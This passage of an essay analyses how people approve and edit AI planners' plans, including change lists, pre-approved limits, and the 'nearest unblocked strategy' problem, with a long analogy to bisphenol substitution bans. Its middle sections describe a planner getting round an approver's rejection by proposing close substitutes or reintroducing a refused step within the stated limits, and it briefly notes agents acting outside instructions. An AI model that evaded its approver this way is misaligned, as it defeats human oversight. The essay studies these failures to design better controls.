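With a list that marks the changed steps, the approver might need to read only two, the one they edited and the one the planner also changed, which takes 40 seconds. Software should make this list by comparing the two versions of the plan, because a summary by the planner may omit a change it made by accident. If the comparison shows only the approver's own edit, the plan doesn't need a second approval. Skipping it would have spared the Magentic-UI users who disliked approving a change they had just requested.

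A list of changed text misses steps whose effect changes but whose wording doesn't. Suppose step 9 reads "email the customers selected in step 4", and the planner changes step 4 so that it selects all customers instead of only those who agreed to receive offers. The list would include step 4 but not step 9, where the harm occurs. The software could also mark every step that depends on a changed one. This would add few steps in a plan where most steps are independent, but in a 50-step chain, where each step depends on the one before, it would mark about half the plan on average.

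Small changes can also add up. If each of ten revisions to a 50-step plan changes one step at random, about nine steps will have changed by the end, though each list of changes showed only one. Comparing the current plan with the last one the approver read in full would show all nine.

The re-approval procedure also affects how the planner should revise the plan. Tewari penalizes each changed step, partly because a human may have approved the old plan. Suppose a repaired plan is worth 6 and changes two steps, while a new plan is worth 8 and changes 20. If we subtract 0.2 for the effort of checking each changed step, the repaired plan is better, at 5.6 against 4. The new plan is better only if the penalty is less than about 0.11 per step. Under full re-approval, however, the approver reads every step of whichever plan is chosen, so if the plans are equally long, reading effort is not a reason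 to prefer the repair.

Tewari proves that when replanning requires no resources, the only reason to keep an old plan is that others depend on it. The proof assumes that replanning finds the best plan available, but the AMBIPOM results suggest that a language model often won't find it. An old plan that has worked in a trial run may therefore be worth keeping even if nobody else depends on it.

The owner can avoid most of the waiting by approving changes in advance within stated limits. She might let the planner change any step as long as the total cost stays under $500, the shop stays open and no customer data leaves her systems. Anthropic offers developers a simple version called "approve and remember", in which a rule lets matching actions skip the prompt after a reviewer has approved one. LangChain lets developers write a test to determine which actions need review.

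Limits protect the owner only from the changes she thought of. A limit on cost does not stop the planner from replacing the sign-up form with a worse one at the same price, and the planner may reintroduce a step she refused, in a different form that the limits allow. Limits on single steps can also permit too much in total. If ten steps may each cost $50 extra, the bill can rise by $500.

The software that enforces a limit can also override the reviewer. LangChain tests whether an action needs review, then runs the test again after the reviewer has answered. If the second test finds that no review is needed, the software ignores the answer and the action goes ahead, even if the reviewer refused it. This could happen if the test depends on something that changes while the reviewer is deciding, such as how much of a budget is left. LangChain tells developers to write tests that always give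 the same result for the same action.

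## When a rejected step returns in another form

An approver can strike a step and then find a very similar one in the revised plan. For instance, if the shop owner strikes the database move because her shop cannot close in December, the planner may propose moving to a different brand of database, which would also close the shop for a day in December. The new step complies with her edit but has the same fault, and if she strikes it too, the planner may have many more like it.

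Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, described a general form of this problem in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. When someone forbids a planner's top-ranked option, its next choice is often the most similar option that the prohibition misses. In the article's example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps with the rubbish, but as it becomes more capable it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers penalise that, and it plans to give them cocaine instead. Once they have penalised every prohibited drug, it considers inventing a new one, and later it plans to pay people to administer heroin. The AI need not be trying to defy anyone, because it still judges plans by the same goal, and whatever made heroin score well makes similar options score well too.

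### Thirteen rejections or one

Suppose the planner scores each way of moving the catalogue by speed and cost. Its first choice scores 10, and twelve variants with different databases, contractors or dates score between 9 and 9.9. All thirteen close the shop in December. A move in January scores only 7 because it finishes later, but it is the highest-scoring plan the owner would approve. If each strike removes only the step she struck, she has to reject 13 proposals before she sees the January plan. If she adds "the shop cannot close in December" to her first strike, and the planner applies this correctly, it proposes the January plan next.

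She may give up before the thirteenth rejection. Suppose the January move is worth 6 to her, any December move is worth 2, and each rejection takes effort equivalent to a loss of 0.5. The 13 rejections needed to reach January would take effort worth 6.5 for a gain of 4, so she would do better to accept the first draft. Persisting is worthwhile only if the effort of each rejection is worth less than about 0.3. The planner gets its first choice much as a proposer does by exploiting the burden of amending, even if the planner has no such strategy.

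A reason helps less if the planner applies it unreliably. Suppose the planner has a 90% chance of recognising that the reason rules out a given variant, independently of the others. It then rules out all twelve only 28% of the time. Otherwise it proposes a variant it misjudged, because that variant still scores above 7. The owner would need 2.2 rejections on average, far fewer than 13, but she could not assume that the second proposal respects her reason.

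### When the argument applies

The argument has three premises: the edit leaves the planner's ranking unchanged, many near-substitutes exist, and the approver's objection is broader than the wording of the edit.

Whether the ranking changes depends on how the edit reaches the planner. A program that searches for the best plan by a fixed standard, like the solver in the travel experiment, will apply the same standard to the remaining options. A comment on the online essay *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives an early example. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko devised strategies for a naval wargame, and when a rule change blocked one, it found a similar one. According to the comment, this happened several times.

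A language model that processes the owner's edit may change its ranking, because the edit is evidence of what she wants. But if the software doesn't indicate that a person intervened, the model may respond as if there had been a technical fault, in which case trying a similar step is sensible.

The number of substitutes varies with the task. Arbital gives noughts and crosses as a case with none, since someone who forbids the centre square can check that no other square serves nearly the same purpose. If only two databases would run on the owner's server, she could strike both quickly. The number of rejections needed depends on how many objectionable options score above the first acceptable one. If January had scored 9.5 instead of 7, and the twelve variants' scores were evenly spaced, she would have needed six rejections.

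The third premise often fails because the approver hoped for a close substitute. If the owner struck the step because of a dispute with the company that sells the database, switching to another brand solves her problem, even in December. The same replacement is then a success, and the two cases differ only in her reason for striking the step.

### What replaced bisphenol A

All three premises can hold when manufacturers face a ban on a substance. They still want a cheap material that works, many similar chemicals exist, and the public objects to the harm rather than to one molecule.

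Thermal paper, used for shop receipts, contains a developer, a chemical that makes the dye appear when heated. The usual developer was bisphenol A (BPA), which disrupts hormones and may damage fertility. In 2016 the European Commission decided to restrict BPA in thermal paper from January 2020, after a French proposal identified a risk to workers, mainly cashiers. The restriction did not cover other bisphenols. The European Chemicals Agency's *The use of bisphenol A and its alternatives in thermal paper* (2020) tracked the response. The table shows how much thermal paper was sold in the EU with each developer, in thousands of tonnes.

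| Developer | 2014 | 2018 | 2019 | Change, 2018–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisphenol A | 247 | 237 | 136 | −101 |
| Bisphenol S | 64 | 104 | 187 | +83 |
| Other developers | 115 | 150 | 154 | +4 |

In the last year before the ban, bisphenol S (BPS), a close chemical relative of the banned substance, accounted for about 96% of the growth in alternatives. The EU has since classified BPS as toxic to reproduction. Other alternatives had grown almost as much as BPS between 2014 and 2018, so manufacturers had other options already on the market. They mostly chose BPS as the deadline approached.

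ECHA had to estimate the developers in some imported paper, but figures from the main European manufacturers' association, whose members have about 65% of the market, show the same pattern. ECHA's projection that BPS paper would reach 307,000 tonnes in 2022 adds no evidence of substitution, because it assumes that three-quarters of the remaining BPA paper switches to BPS.

Substitution can also follow public concern without a general ban. In Japan, manufacturers phased BPA out of baby bottles and some other products after 2000 because of consumer worries. In *Temporal trends in bisphenol exposures and associated health risk among Japanese women*, Lyu, Harada and colleagues tested stored urine samples taken from 133 women in the Kyoto area between 1993 and 2016. BPA levels fell and bisphenols E and F became more common, but total bisphenol levels did not change significantly. The trends are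 uncertain because the samples came from different women each time, with at most 26 in any year.

Lyu and colleagues judged the combined risk from BPA and the two substitutes insignificant for all of these women. They used a safe limit for BPA from 2015 and equivalent limits for the substitutes. The European Food Safety Authority cut the BPA limit 20,000-fold in 2023, so that judgement may no longer hold.

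### Banning a class

Switzerland banned both BPA and BPS from thermal paper in 2020. According to *Evaluating the efficiency of the 2020 ban of BPA and BPS* (2023), 60.3% of the paper in a 2021 survey used Pergafast 201, a less toxic developer that is not a bisphenol. The survey found little use of the BPS relatives that remained legal. This suggests that a slightly wider ban can push manufacturers towards a better substitute. However, the Swiss survey came two years after the EU figures, and differences between the markets may explain some of the contrast.

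The Swiss ban also shows that a substitute can remain in use even when a ban covers it. The share of paper containing BPS rose from 3.1% in 2013–2014 to 19.1% in 2021, when this use was already illegal. The Swiss chemicals office, Anmeldestelle Chemikalien, concluded that enforcement needed spot checks and penalties.

Later rules cover more of the family.

| Rule | What it bans | What it leaves available |
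|---|---|---|
| EU, thermal paper, 2020 | BPA | BPS and every other developer |
| Switzerland, thermal paper, 2020 | BPA and BPS | Other bisphenols, and developers that are not bisphenols |
| EU, food-contact materials, adopted 2024 | BPA and other bisphenols or derivatives that the EU classes as seriously hazardous, with exemptions | Bisphenols without that classification |
| Washington State, thermal paper, 2026 | All intentionally added bisphenols | Developers that are not bisphenols |

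The EU's newer rule, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/3190* (2024), bans a substance other than BPA only if it has the chemical structure of a bisphenol or bisphenol derivative and the EU has classified it as a serious hazard, for example because it causes cancer or disrupts hormones. This avoids banning harmless related chemicals, but a new bisphenol stays legal until officials have assessed it.

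Washington's rule for thermal paper requires no such assessment. It bans all bisphenols, harmful or not, and puts more of the burden of proof on the manufacturer. According to *Bisphenols* in the Washington Administrative Code, the state presumes that a manufacturer added bisphenols on purpose if the paper contains more than 200 parts per million, but the manufacturer may submit evidence to the contrary. For drink cans, the state bans bisphenol-based linings but exempts one bisphenol, TMBPF. A close relative of a banned chemical can be an acceptable substitute, and a ban on the whole class would have excluded this one.

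None of these rules bans poisonous developers as such, which is closer to what people want. Arbital uses the word "poisonous" to explain why prohibitions leave gaps. To a person it is a single idea, but the set of poisonous molecules is extremely complicated, so any short chemical definition will miss some of them or include harmless ones.

### Whether a planner can learn the reason

A manufacturer can understand why the public dislikes BPA and still prefer the cheapest legal substitute. A planner that tries to satisfy the approver has no such motive, so it should treat the edit as information about what the approver wants.

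*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* illustrates this with a cleaning robot. After someone tells it not to break white vases, it breaks a blue one, and after the next correction, a red one. The essay suggests that the robot should look for the rule behind the corrections and conclude that it shouldn't break vases. One comment argues that neural networks tend to find such rules, because "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of forbidden colours. A reply points out that this only helps when the simplest rule is the intended one. If the shop owner strikes two steps that move the catalogue in December, "never move the catalogue" fits her edits as well as "not in December" does. A planner that settles on the broader rule will drop a step she wanted.

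Even a planner that treats edits as evidence may offer a close substitute first. Suppose it scores each plan by its estimated worth to the owner if she has no objection to it. After the first strike, it assigns equal probability to her objecting to the brand and to her objecting to closing in December. Another brand in December is worth 9.9 if she objected to the brand and nothing if she objected to December, so it is worth 4.95 on average. January is worth 7 either way. If the planner had only one more chance, it should propose January unless it was at least 71% sure that the brand was the problem.

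If the owner can reject again, the planner can propose the other brand first and fall back on January if she refuses. This is worth 8.45 on average, minus half the loss a rejection causes her, so it beats proposing January at once unless that loss exceeds 2.9. A close substitute is therefore weak evidence that the planner has ignored her. The planner would learn from her response which explanation was right, so she would need to reject at most twice. But the calculation assumes that she notices when the December closure returns, and reviewers often miss such faults. Asking her why she struck the step would usually be easier and safer.

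Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a broader objection in the comments on Yudkowsky's article. He agreed that a system that maximises a fixed goal, with penalties added for each bad result, "looks totally doomed", so he thought it unlikely that anyone would build one and expected reasonable researchers to work on other designs. Yudkowsky replied that even an agent designed to do what its overseer would approve of would probably search a large space for the highest-scoring option. Today's language models don't fit either description neatly, so experiments are needed to find out how they respond to an edit.

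Recent software tries to learn from edits, but often from what the user changed rather than why. *DoubleAgents* (2025) has a language model compare its plan with the user's version and summarise the difference. In one example, the user removed Tracy and Jack from a list of people to contact but kept Tanya and Adam, both faculty members. The summary suggests that the user wants faculty members, but the user may have removed Tracy and Jack only because they were on holiday.

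*Promptile* (2026) stores fragments of a user's past prompts and suggests them later. If the user often rejects a fragment in a particular situation, the software gives it a lower priority in comparable cases. This should stop the same suggestion from returning, but it may not lower the priority of close substitutes. Developers can also train the model itself on users' edits. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyses methods for this training, which could in principle also change the planner's ranking for later plans.

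*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) gives some evidence on how well models use an explanation. A language model planted errors in written responses and wrote short replies from an imaginary user. Some replies corrected the error, some only identified it, and others said only that the response was wrong. When the reply identified the error without correcting it, Gemini-3-Flash fixed it in 90.9% of cases, compared with 81.7% without feedback, which cut the failures by about half.

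The model had to repair one faulty response, which is easier than applying an objection to a dozen new proposals. But it could find many of the planted errors by itself, whereas a planner could not learn by checking its work that the owner cannot close in December. An explanation might therefore help more with preferences than with facts. There still seems to be little direct evidence on whether models generalise from a correction to the reason behind it. In tasks with a known set of bad substitutes, researchers could strike a planner's first choice with and without giving a reason, and count how many of those substitutes it then proposes.

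AI agents have also sometimes acted outside their instructions, so a planner that has correctly understood a reason may still not follow it.

### What the approver can ask for

The easiest remedy is to state a reason for striking the step. People in the AMBIPOM study seldom did this unprompted, so software could show a short optional question after each strike. The reason also has to be about as broad as the objection. "We can't close on 10 December" leaves the other dates open, and "I don't want any disruption" may rule out January.

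The owner can also ban a class of effect, such as any step that takes the shop offline in December. Software can sometimes enforce such a ban itself, whereas the planner has to interpret a reason for rejection. The ban also continues to apply when the planner revises other steps. But someone, usually the planner, has to predict what each step will do. To avoid relying on that prediction, the software could follow Washington's presumption and assume that any change to the live database closes the shop unless a trial run shows otherwise. A close substitute can still get around a ban on effects, for instance if it keeps the shop open but stops it from taking payments.

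Arbital recommends going further and letting an AI choose only from approved kinds of action. EU law on food-contact plastics works partly this way, with a list of authorised substances from which the 2024 regulation removed BPA and BPS. An approved list excludes unforeseen substitutes, but the owner would have to work out in advance which methods are acceptable, and that is much of the work she wanted the planner to do. An approved list makes more sense for a few dangerous powers, such as deleting customer records.

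A third remedy is to require the planner to state how a replacement step's results differ from the original's and which stay the same. For the second database, the statement might read, "This one costs $40 less. The shop still closes for a day in December." The second sentence is the useful one, and comparing the text of the two steps wouldn't reveal it, because only the brand name changed. The statement helps even if the owner gave no reason for rejecting the original step, or didn't know her reason until she saw the alternative.

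The statement is reliable only if the planner reports the results accurately. The European Commission faces a similar problem with manufacturers. Under its regulation, they must declare in writing that their products comply, and authorities can demand the supporting documents. The owner could likewise ask for the result of a trial run when a mistake would be serious.

For most edits, a short reason is probably enough. If the next proposal has the same fault, the planner has either misunderstood the reason or failed to apply it. Then a ban on the effect or a statement of what has changed is likely to save her more time than striking the step a third time.
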